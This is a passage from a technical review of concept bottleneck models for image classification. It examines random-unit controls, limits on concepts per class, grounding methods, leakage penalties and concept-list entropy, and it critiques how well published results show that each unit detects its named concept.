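Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that it can take far fewer than *d* random units to recover everything. A network's features are often redundant. In the example, add a third feature that always equals the sum of the other two, $a_3 = a_1 + a_2$. Every image then lies on a plane in the three-dimensional space of features, and two units are enough to recover all three values:

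$$a_1 = 0.6u_1 - 0.2u_2, \qquad a_2 = -0.2u_1 + 0.4u_2, \qquad a_3 = 0.4u_1 + 0.2u_2.$$

More generally, suppose the features always lie in a flat subspace of *m* dimensions, so that $a = Uz$ for a fixed matrix *U* and a list *z* of *m* numbers. With at least *m* random units, collected in a matrix *P*, the concept scores are $c = Pa = PUz$. The original features are then almost certain to be recoverable as

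$$a = U\,(PU)^{\dagger}\,c,$$

where † marks the pseudoinverse, which undoes the multiplication by *PU*. The label predictor only has to apply this formula and then the original classifier. Both steps are linear, so a single linear layer can do the whole job. A network with 2,048 features that varied in only 100 independent ways would need 100 random units.

Real features probably don't lie exactly on a flat subspace, so Schmalwasser and colleagues also consider curved surfaces. They use a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which says that enough random projections approximately preserve the distances between points. For points on a smooth *m*-dimensional surface, the number of projections needed grows linearly with *m* but only logarithmically with *d*. It also increases with the surface's size and curvature. A modest number of random units could therefore plausibly preserve most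 of what the network computed. However, recovering features from a curved surface may require a non-linear label predictor, and most CBMs use a linear one. The argument shows that a suitable predictor can exist, but training may not find it.

Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore tested random projections with an ordinary linear label predictor. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, they froze CLIP's version of ResNet-50 and drew each concept unit's weights at random. They scaled every unit's weight vector to the same length, froze the weights and trained only the label predictor. As the number of units rose, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. They also trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the network's features from the random scores. Its error fell steadily as they added units, as one would expect if the label predictor works by recovering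 the features.

They then compared these random bottlenecks with post-hoc CBMs that had the same number of meaningful units. Some of these CBMs learned their concepts from Broden, a collection of images with labelled concepts. Others learned them from vision-language models, using phrases from Broden, GPT-3 or ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. The meaningful concepts did only slightly better than the random projections, and results were similar on CUB, CIFAR-10 and a set of artificial images. Because the sizes match, the number of units can't explain the small difference.

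### Allowing only a few units per class

If random units succeed by pooling many weak pieces of information, limiting how many units each class can use should reduce their accuracy most. Srivastava and colleagues measured the number of units per class with the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class in the label predictor. At an NEC of 5, a class score depends on five concepts on average, few enough for a person to check. The bottleneck can contain many more than five units because different classes can use different ones.

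They compared randomly initialised concept layers with label-free CBMs on five datasets, first at an NEC of 5 and then averaged over six values from 5 to 30:

| Data | Random units in the bottleneck | Random, NEC 5 | Label-free, NEC 5 | Random, average | Label-free, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 67.6% | 84.1% | 77.5% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 29.5% | 56.5% | 47.2% | 62.2% |
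| CUB | 512 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 73.4% | 69.1% |
| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 2,048 | 17.6% | 37.7% | 28.6% | 42.1% |
| ImageNet | 4,096 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 62.0% | 67.9% |

With the limit, the two kinds of model differ clearly in accuracy on four of the datasets. On CIFAR-100, five random units per class give roughly half the accuracy of five label-free units, although both models use the same CLIP network. This doesn't contradict the CIFAR-100 results of Schmalwasser and colleagues, because they encouraged their label predictor to use few units but didn't cap the number.

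CUB is the exception. At an NEC of 5, random units beat the label-free CBM there by 15 points. Srivastava and colleagues conclude from the table that a low NEC controls leakage, because it makes the random layer much less accurate, but on CUB the layer's accuracy is only 4.5 points below its average. One possible reason is that the frozen network had already been trained to tell CUB's species apart. Photographs of the same species would then have similar features, and many random directions would separate some species from others. This can't be the whole explanation, since the network used for ImageNet had also been trained on ImageNet's classes. The random layer also had more units. If the label-free CBM had the 211 units that Oikarinen and colleagues reported for CUB, the label predictor could pick the best five for each species from more than twice as many units in the random layer.

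The number of available units also affected the results for Yan and colleagues' method for shortening concept lists. At an NEC of 5, it scored 53.7% on CIFAR-10 and 14.6% on CIFAR-100, below the random layer on both. Srivastava and colleagues explain that the method's label predictor connects every class to every concept, so an NEC of 5 leaves it five concepts for the whole dataset. With the random layer, each class could use a different five of the 1,024 units. The low scores therefore don't show that each of the five concepts was less informative than a random direction.

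Yan and colleagues found that the choice of concepts matters a great deal with somewhat longer lists. They trained 32 vectors to distinguish the classes while staying close to CLIP's text vectors, then replaced each with the nearest phrase from GPT-3's list. A classifier using these 32 phrases correctly identified 60.3% of the CUB birds, compared with 40.6% for a random sample of 32 phrases from the same list. Grouping the phrases by meaning and taking one from each of 32 groups gave 32.8%, and choosing those with the highest average CLIP scores gave 18.0%.

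The 60.3% accuracy doesn't show that the chosen phrases describe what the model detects, because the search selected them for how well their scores helped to predict the species. When Yan and colleagues ran the same search on phrases that GPT-3 had written for ImageNet's classes, accuracy on CUB was 60.4%. Some of those classes are birds, so many of the phrases may still have been relevant, but phrases written for CUB's species evidently weren't necessary to reach this accuracy.

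High accuracy with few units means that each unit carries a lot of information about the class, but a shortcut can provide this information as well as a correctly named concept can. For example, a CUB model could have 200 units that each recognise one species perfectly but are named after attributes, so that the unit for crows is called "black tail". Its label predictor would need only one unit per class and would make no mistakes. At an NEC of 5, this model would easily beat both random directions and accurate attribute detectors, even though its "black tail" unit would give a low score to every black-tailed bird that isn't a crow.

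### A non-linear concept encoder

Tapli and colleagues propose a different remedy, besides a score for judging a concept list before training. They replace the single linear concept layer with two linear layers, separated by a step that sets negative values to zero, called a ReLU. The concept scores are then

$$c = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 a),$$

and because of the ReLU, the model as a whole is no longer a linear classifier on the network's features.

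In a comparison with ten training runs for each set of concepts, replacing GPT-3's phrases with random strings made little difference to the linear CBM's accuracy but lowered the non-linear CBM's accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points. With random strings, accuracy also varied more from run to run and was significantly lower on Places365.

The non-linear CBM had an accuracy of 85.5% with GPT-3's phrases. With random words such as "yeoxs" and "hboxpfschan" as its concepts, accuracy fell by about 25 points, to about 60%, while random guessing would give 1%. Anyone who saw only the 60% might well take it as evidence that the concepts were meaningful.

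Tapli and colleagues say that the ReLU prevents the model from bypassing the bottleneck by multiplying matrices together. In fact, it prevents only part of the multiplication. With a linear label predictor, the class scores are

$$s = W_f W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 a),$$

and $W_f W_2$ is still a product of two matrices. The model has become a linear classifier on the hidden layer, $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 a)$. If there are enough independent concept units, the label predictor can recover any linear classifier on that layer, whatever the units are called. The earlier argument applies again, one layer further in.

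Accuracy probably fell because the hidden layer is trained only to reproduce SAIL's scores, not to keep information about the class. Scores for phrases about the classes vary systematically from class to class, so a layer that reproduces them has to preserve many of the differences between classes. Reproducing the scores for random strings presumably requires fewer of those differences, and a linear label predictor can't restore the ones that the ReLU has removed. Tapli and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also used 4,751 phrases but only 2,500 random strings, so the number of units may account for some of the fall. A comparison using lists of equal length, like the one on CIFAR-100, would settle that.

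The experiment shows that the accuracy of a non-linear CBM can depend strongly on its concept list, and that GPT-3's phrases were more useful than random strings for these classes, but not that the units detect what the phrases describe. If SAIL's scores for "tail" depend mostly on the kind of object, as Kazmierczak and colleagues found for CLIP's, a unit trained on them will help distinguish cats from gondolas. Replacing "tail" with "yeoxs" would then lower the model's accuracy, even though the unit had never detected a tail.

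Without distillation, the ReLU also reduced accuracy with GPT-3's phrases from 87.96% to 82.27%, and distillation recovered only part of the loss. On Places365, the distilled non-linear CBM reached 35.4%, compared with 47.3% for a linear probe on the same network. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to test the distilled models for leakage, even though the models' top concepts look relevant.

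### What equal accuracy implies about the names

In the two-feature example, suppose that $a_1$ measures how black a bird's tail is and $a_2$ how black its head is. One model has the units "black tail" = $a_1$ and "black head" = $a_2$, with weights of 1 and −1. A second has the same units and weights, but with the two names swapped. A third has the random units $u_1$ and $u_2$, under any names, with weights of 0.8 and −0.6. All three compute the class score $a_1 - a_2$, so they make the same prediction for every photograph and have the same accuracy on any test set, even though only the first model's names are right.

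Accuracy therefore isn't evidence that a unit's name is correct. If a bottleneck would pass 85% about as often with meaningless names as with correct ones, passing 85% gives a reader no reason to be more confident in the names. The random models also don't show that the first model's names are wrong, because that model's "black tail" unit responds to the tail whether or not a random bottleneck classifies equally well. The random-word control doesn't examine the label-free CBM's "black tail" unit, so it can't show whether that unit is more like the first model's or the second's.

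Low accuracy is also poor evidence that a concept unit is misnamed. Yan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the birds in CUB from three sets of 312 scores. Accuracy was 47.4% with crowdworkers' yes-or-no labels for the dataset's own attributes, 52.6% with CLIP's scores for attributes designed by people, and 65.2% with CLIP's scores for phrases selected from GPT-3's list. With 32 attributes, the gap between human labels and CLIP's scores for human-designed attributes was larger. Accuracy was 9.8% with the human labels, this time weighted by the annotators' confidence, and 28.7% with CLIP's scores.

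Yan and colleagues attribute the weak results of the human labels to noise, which is surely part of the reason. But a yes-or-no label for "black tail" also conveys only one fact about the bird, whereas CLIP's graded score for the same words can reflect the head, the body and the background. The human labels gave the lowest accuracy of the three, even though the crowdworkers judged each attribute by name.

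## Training methods and checks that tie a unit to its concept

Class accuracy doesn't show whether a "black tail" unit detects black tails, so researchers have tried to train units to match their names. Some take concept labels from object detectors or a few human annotations. Others restrict each score to part of the image or penalise information that the concept doesn't account for. Most of these methods improve the quantity they target, but few of the published results rule out the possibility that a unit recognises the species instead of the concept.

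### Labels from detected objects

Srivastava and colleagues designed VLG-CBM to learn from objects found in the image instead of CLIP's scores for the whole image. A language model first lists visual features for each class. For every training image, the object detector Grounding DINO then draws a box around each feature it finds from that class's list. VLG-CBM labels a concept as present if it has a box with a confidence above 0.15. It discards phrases that never get a box, which should remove concepts such as "loud music" that no photograph can show.

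The concept layer learns to predict these yes-or-no labels. Some training images are crops that show only one randomly chosen box, with only that box's concept marked as present. A crop that fits tightly around a black tail contains no head, so the unit can fit the label only by responding to the tail. Cropping favours grounding more directly than any other part of the method. In the uncropped photographs, however, the unit can still use the whole bird, because the training loss doesn't depend on where the evidence lies.

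Searching only for the class's own features also creates a new shortcut. Suppose the crow's list includes "black tail" and the grackle's doesn't, although both birds have one. Grounding DINO then never searches grackle images for a black tail, so every grackle gets the label "absent". A unit that depends only on the tail can't separate the two birds. With equal numbers of each, its lowest possible loss is 0.69, reached by always outputting 0.5, while a unit that recognises crows can fit every label. Searching every image for the features of all classes would remove this shortcut but would probably produce more false detections.

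The detector's errors are another problem. Srivastava and colleagues compared its boxes with CUB's concept labels and found an average recall of 0.97 but a precision of only 0.72, so more than a quarter of the concepts it marked were absent according to the labels. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 lowered recall from 0.99 to 0.87 and left precision at about 0.71. The detector's confidence therefore hardly distinguishes correct boxes from wrong ones. Debole and colleagues reported a precision of 0.97 for the same detector on CUB, so the measured precision probably depends on the search phrases and the reference labels.

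*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later model that uses another detector, OWLv2, but also searches only for the class's own concepts. Its main change is to replace the label predictor's separate weights for each class with a second concept layer, which converts the class name into concept scores. The model multiplies these by the image's scores, concept by concept, and adds up the few largest products. This makes it harder to assemble a classifier from arbitrary units. But training adjusts both concept layers to reduce the class error as well as the concept error, so information about the class can still enter the concept scores. With five concepts per prediction, average accuracy on four datasets was 71.1%, about 2.5 points above VLG-CBM, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the names fit the units better.

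### Five concepts per class

VLG-CBM also limits the NEC, the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight per class. To reach an NEC of 5, Srivastava and colleagues start with a penalty so strong that the label predictor uses almost no concepts. They weaken the penalty until the NEC is close to 5, then remove the smallest weights to reach exactly 5.

The limit of five units per class stops the label predictor from combining weak clues from hundreds of random units. In a network with 512 features, five random units chosen in advance would lower the theoretical bound on the error by only 5/512, or about 1%. The label predictor does better because it can pick the five most useful units for each class.

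How well the limit works as a control depends on the frozen network. Srivastava and colleagues tested CUB and ImageNet with CLIP's image network and with a network trained on the dataset's own classes. At an NEC of 5, accuracy was:

| Data | Frozen network | Random units | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB | Trained on CUB | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |
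| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |

Random units did surprisingly well on CUB with a network trained to tell the species apart, but this result largely disappears with CLIP's network, although both random layers had 512 units. This suggests that the random units did well because of the species training. The random-unit test is therefore harder to pass on a network trained this way, and a comparison is fair only if both sets of units use the same network.

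VLG-CBM beat the random units in every comparison. On CUB, its lead was 35 points with CLIP's network and 7 with the network trained on CUB. Some of this lead may come from how it gets its labels. If a phrase appears on only one species' list, its label is positive only for that species, so the unit can become a species detector with an attribute's name, which is an advantage under the limit.

The limit does make a short explanation more complete. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each CUB species, 0.12% of predictions changed for VLG-CBM, which already had an NEC of 5, compared with 49.2% for the label-free CBM and 81.4% for LaBo. A list of the label-free CBM's five highest-weighted concepts for each species therefore leaves out evidence that decides about half of the model's predictions.

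### Scores tied to a place in the image

Other methods try to make a concept's score depend on the image region that shows the concept. Jeon and colleagues, cited by Saralajew and colleagues, showed the need for this when they deleted that region from the image and found that label-free CBMs' scores kept 87% to 90% of their value.

Kazmierczak and colleagues tried to correct CLIP's scores without retraining it. Their method, CHILI, applies to versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer. This kind of network cuts the picture into patches and processes them in layers, each containing several attention heads that combine information from the patches. The score for image *I* and phrase *T* is approximately a sum of separate contributions:

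$$S(I,T) = \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}A_{i,l,h}(T) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $A_{i,l,h}$ is the contribution of patch *i* through head *h* in layer *l*, and ε collects the remaining terms. The contributions of one head form a small map of the image. CHILI first smooths the map to remove isolated extreme values, which tend to store information about the whole picture. It then compares the map with outlines of the concept in a set of training images. The overlap, called intersection over union (IoU), is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. Each head gets the weight

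$$w_{l,h} = \text{average of } \left(1 - e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{IoU}}\right),$$

where α is a setting. The method counts the share $w_{l,h}$ of the head's contribution as evidence from the object itself and the rest as context. The CBM uses only the object part.

Suppose two heads each add 10 to an image's score for "tail". The first head's maps have an IoU of 0.6 with the outlines, and the second head's maps have an IoU of 0.05. With α = 2, the weights are about 0.70 and 0.095, so the object part is 7.0 + 0.95, or about 7.9 of the original 20.

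Using the object part instead of the full score raised the AUC for detecting visible concepts within a class from 0.550 to 0.587 on MonumAI, from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet and from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB. Detection clearly improved on ImageNet, but on CUB the corrected score is still little better than guessing. The maps' average overlap with concepts in ImageNet rose only slightly, from 46.2% to 47.7%.

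The gains are small partly because each weight applies to a whole head. The object part therefore keeps some of what the head takes from outside the concept, and each head has the same weight for "tail" as for "beak". A contribution that appears at the tail may also contain information that earlier layers moved there from the bird's head. Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that they neglect such indirect effects.

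Replacing the full score with the object part lowered the CBM's accuracy on CUB only from 65.05% to 64.90%. The paper infers that evidence from the objects dominates the model's decisions on that dataset. But the object part may still contain most of the information about the species, which would fit its near-chance detection of visible concepts.

*Show and Tell* (2025) builds location into the concept labels. It draws a red circle around one point in the picture and uses CLIP to score how well the marked picture matches each concept phrase. Repeating this over a grid of points gives a map for each concept, which the concept layer learns to reproduce. In a bird photo, a reader can then see where "black tail" scored highest. However, the circle leaves the rest of the bird visible, so the score at the tail can still depend on the head.

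*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* starts from phrases that combine a part with an attribute. It uses CLIP's scores to learn prototypes (reference patterns for the concepts) that steer each concept towards the relevant region. The concept score still comes from features averaged over the whole image, so the method encourages locality but doesn't enforce it.

Saralajew and colleagues did enforce it with their patch-based CBM. To measure how much species information the concept scores contained, they froze the scores and trained a separate classifier on them. Its accuracy was 72% with an ordinary ResNet-50 and 43% with the patch-based network. The best classifier trained on the human per-image labels reached 37.5%, though errors in those labels make this a rough comparison. Most of the excess species information therefore entered through features that cover large areas. Training the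 concept scores on the class error as well raised the separate classifier's accuracy again and lowered concept accuracy.

A unit restricted to a small patch can still use the wrong patch. The patch-based units for other parts of the bird often relied on the head. Restricting the area makes this mistake easy to see because the position of the evidence is known, but the labels still influence which position the unit uses.

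### A few human labels

Selvaraj and colleagues' linear layer, trained on CLIP's image features, adds a correction to CLIP's own concept scores. Its training combines three losses. The first compares the corrected scores with human labels where those exist. The second measures the error in predicting the class. The third, a contrastive loss, makes concept scores similar within a class and different between classes, which extends the effect of the few labels to other images.

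| Data | Images with human labels | Concept accuracy, CLIP alone | Concept accuracy, corrected | Class accuracy, CLIP alone | Class accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 9 per species | 24.4% | 63.5% | 75.8% | 81.5% |
| AwA2 | 10 per class | 49.0% | 81.1% | 90.1% | 93.2% |
| RIVAL | 8 per class | 58.9% | 77.5% | 95.6% | 98.5% |

The labels made up 30% of those available for CUB, 1.4% for AwA2 and 0.1% for RIVAL. The corrected scores also fit the example pictures better. CLIP had given the red bird a red eye and wing, but the corrected model's top concepts for it included "black eye" and "black wing".

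The contrastive loss may nevertheless encourage units to rely on the species. For image *i* and another image *j* of the same class, it is

$$-\ln\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(C_i,C_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{m\ne i}e^{\mathrm{sim}(C_i,C_m)/\tau}},$$

where *C* is an image's list of concept scores, sim is cosine similarity and τ is a constant. The sum covers image *j* and images of other classes. Suppose there is only one other image, and it shows a different species with nearly the same attributes. If both similarities are 0.95, the loss is 0.69. With τ = 0.1, it falls to 0.007 if the model lowers the similarity between the two species to 0.45. Training thus favours exaggerating the few differences between the birds or encoding differences that the concepts don't describe.

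Selvaraj and colleagues found that the pairs of CUB species their model confused most, such as the California gull and the western gull, had highly similar human labels on average. Correct concept scores for the two gulls should therefore be similar, but the loss pushes them apart.

They also report that the corrected scores vary less within each class and differ more between classes, and count both changes as better alignment with the concepts. But a unit that recognises the species instead of the concept would produce the same changes. The average distance between the scores and the human labels also fell from 14.04 to 3.22, which is better evidence of alignment, although it doesn't show which part of the bird a unit uses.

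Expert labels can also name properties that aren't visible. For a model trained on AwA2, the top eight concepts for a picture of a chimpanzee included "fast", "strong" and "smelly". These may describe chimpanzees accurately, but a unit can predict "smelly" from a photograph only by recognising the kind of animal.

### Penalties on leakage

Another approach is to penalise leakage during training. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced f-CBM, which takes both a picture and a text as input. For concept *j*, its penalty is

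$$L_{\mathrm{leak}} = \left[\frac{I(\hat c_j;Y)-I(c_j;Y)}{H(Y)}\right]^2.$$

The numerator is the difference that defines task leakage, and *H*(*Y*) is the amount of information needed to identify the class. With four equally common classes, *H*(*Y*) is 2 bits. If the label contains 0.5 bits of information about the class and the score contains 0.9 bits, the penalty is (0.4/2)² = 0.04.

The model also replaces the linear label predictor with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve relating each concept's score to each class. This makes the label predictor more flexible, so training can fit the labels with less extra information encoded in the concept scores.

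Moreau and colleagues tested each change on a model that sorted news articles with photographs into sport, music, food and technology. The penalty reduced task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. The more flexible label predictor roughly halved the concept error.

Their results for CUB are less convincing. They used 15 of the 200 species and compared f-CBM with an independent CBM:

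| Version of CLIP | Model | Species accuracy | Concept error | Task leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Independent CBM | 66.2% | 0.121 | 0.032 |
| Smaller | f-CBM | 79.3% | 0.200 | 0.026 |
| Larger | Independent CBM | 72.3% | 0.081 | 0.025 |
| Larger | f-CBM | 85.3% | 0.273 | 0.045 |

With the larger version, f-CBM had more leakage than the independent CBM, which contradicts the paper's claim that f-CBM has much lower leakage than its competitors on every dataset and with both versions. The test also provides little evidence about detecting concepts in pictures, because a "black tail" unit could get its answer from text supplied with the image. This version of CUB has no text descriptions, so Moreau and colleagues generated one for each photograph from its labelled attributes and gave the model both.

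Even a perfect leakage penalty can't establish that a unit detects its named concept, because it compares only amounts of information. If there are four equally common species, one for each combination of a black or white head and a black or white tail, the true tail colour contains 1 bit of information about the species. A "black tail" unit that responds to heads also contains 1 bit, so its penalty is zero. The error would still raise the separate concept loss, since the unit is wrong about two of the four species. But if the training set contained only the two species with matching heads and tails, both the penalty and the concept loss would be zero.

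Squaring the difference also penalises a score that contains too little information about the class. With labels that describe the species, this could weaken a unit's grounding. When branches hide some of the tails, the unit's score contains less information about the species than the label does, and the penalty pushes the unit to get the missing information from the rest of the bird.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a related penalty on any information in a unit beyond its concept. This includes more than information about the class, so in principle it could also penalize a tail score that encodes the background. The penalty has the same problem when two attributes always occur together, because a tail score based on the head then contains no information beyond the tail label.

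Moreau and colleagues also replaced predicted concept scores with the reference values and measured whether class accuracy improved. This tests whether the label predictor uses each score in line with its concept's name. On the news data, f-CBM was the only model whose accuracy consistently rose as they corrected more concepts. However, the reference values came from CLIP and a text-similarity model, so the test shows that f-CBM can use those models' scores correctly but would not reveal errors in the scores.

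### Screening the vocabulary

Tapli and colleagues propose judging the concept list before training. Their score needs only the images, the phrases and a vision-language model. For each image, the model scores every phrase, and the method rescales the scores using their mean and standard deviation over the training data. It then turns them into shares that add up to 1 and computes the entropy of the shares:

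$$p_k = \frac{e^{c_k}}{\sum_j e^{c_j}}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k\ln p_k.$$

Entropy is low when a few phrases have most of the total and highest when all phrases have equal shares. With four phrases and rescaled scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the shares are about 0.71, 0.096, 0.096 and 0.096, and the entropy is 0.92. Four equal scores would give ln 4, or 1.39. The idea is that a relevant list should contain a few phrases that clearly fit each image.

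Because concept lists differ in length, Tapli and colleagues use only the 100 highest scores per image, so the maximum is ln 100 = 4.605. They compared relevant concepts with words about Roman law and random strings of letters:

| Data | Vision-language model | Relevant concepts | Roman law | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | SAIL | 3.660 | 4.504 | 4.565 |
| ImageNet100 | CLIP | 4.479 | 4.480 | 4.555 |
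| CUB | SAIL | 4.305 | 4.491 | 4.553 |
| CUB | CLIP | 4.456 | 4.422 | 4.542 |
| Places365 | SAIL | 3.077 | 4.505 | 4.566 |
| Places365 | CLIP | 4.482 | 4.472 | 4.557 |

With SAIL, the relevant concepts score clearly better than the irrelevant ones on every dataset. With CLIP, they are practically tied with Roman law on ImageNet100 and score worse on the other two datasets. Tapli and colleagues also tested FLAIR and SigLIP. The relevant list had lower entropy than the random strings in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, but lower entropy than Roman law in only eight. This doesn't support their claim of a clear and consistent separation between relevant and irrelevant concepts. The score is least useful for CLIP, the model that researchers use most and that many CBMs get their labels from.

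A second version averages the scores over all images of a class before computing the entropy, to measure whether the concepts help with the task. With CLIP, the relevant list again scored worse than the Roman law list on CUB.

Tapli and colleagues also used the score to clean up a list made of 75% CUB attributes and 25% random words, repeatedly removing the concept whose removal lowered the entropy most. According to the supplement, random words made up 17.9% of the concepts removed this way and 13.7% of those removed at random. Random removal should take about 25% of its concepts from the random words, so the figures can't be right as described. They may instead be the shares of the random words that each procedure removed. In that case, the method removed somewhat more random words than chance but still left more than 80% of them in the list.

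A low entropy also doesn't show that the right phrases score highest. If a vision-language model swapped its scores for "black head" and "black tail" on every image, the entropy would stay the same. Entropy also wouldn't reveal the error if CLIP confidently assigned "yellow bill" to a yellow bird whose bill is another color. It can help to reject a list, at least with SAIL, but it can't confirm what a particular unit detects.

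### Matching checks to failures

The easiest checks need no concept labels, but they examine the concept list or the model as a whole. Checking whether a single unit matches its name requires evidence about the concept in particular images, such as human labels, the positions of parts, or pictures in which someone has changed the attribute.

| Check | Failure it can detect | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
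| Replace the concepts with the same number of random words or units, on the same frozen network and at the same NEC | Class accuracy that doesn't depend on the choice of concepts | Images with class labels |
| Compute the entropy of the concept list | A list with few phrases that stand out for any image | Images and a vision-language model that separates known relevant and irrelevant lists |
| Keep only the largest weights and count changed predictions | A short explanation that omits much of the evidence for the class | Images |
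| Compare scores with labels for each image | A unit that reports what is typical of the class instead of what is visible | Human labels for individual images |
| Compare images that have the same concept value but differ in other ways | A score that changes with accompanying features | Per-image labels and varied combinations of concepts |
| Cover the named part, then an unrelated part | A unit that relies on other parts of the image | Positions or outlines of the parts |
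| Compare the most active area with the position of the part | Evidence that appears in the wrong place | Positions of the parts and a reliable way to locate the evidence |
| Replace one attribute and leave the rest of the object unchanged | A unit that follows the species or another correlated feature | Edited images that people have checked |
| Search for changes outside the region that move the score | A score that someone could manipulate from elsewhere in the image | Outlines of the regions and access to the model's gradients |
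| Measure task leakage | A score with more information about the class than its concept has | Reliable concept labels and class labels |
| Replace predicted scores with true values | A label predictor that relies on something other than the concept's meaning | Reliable concept values for test images |
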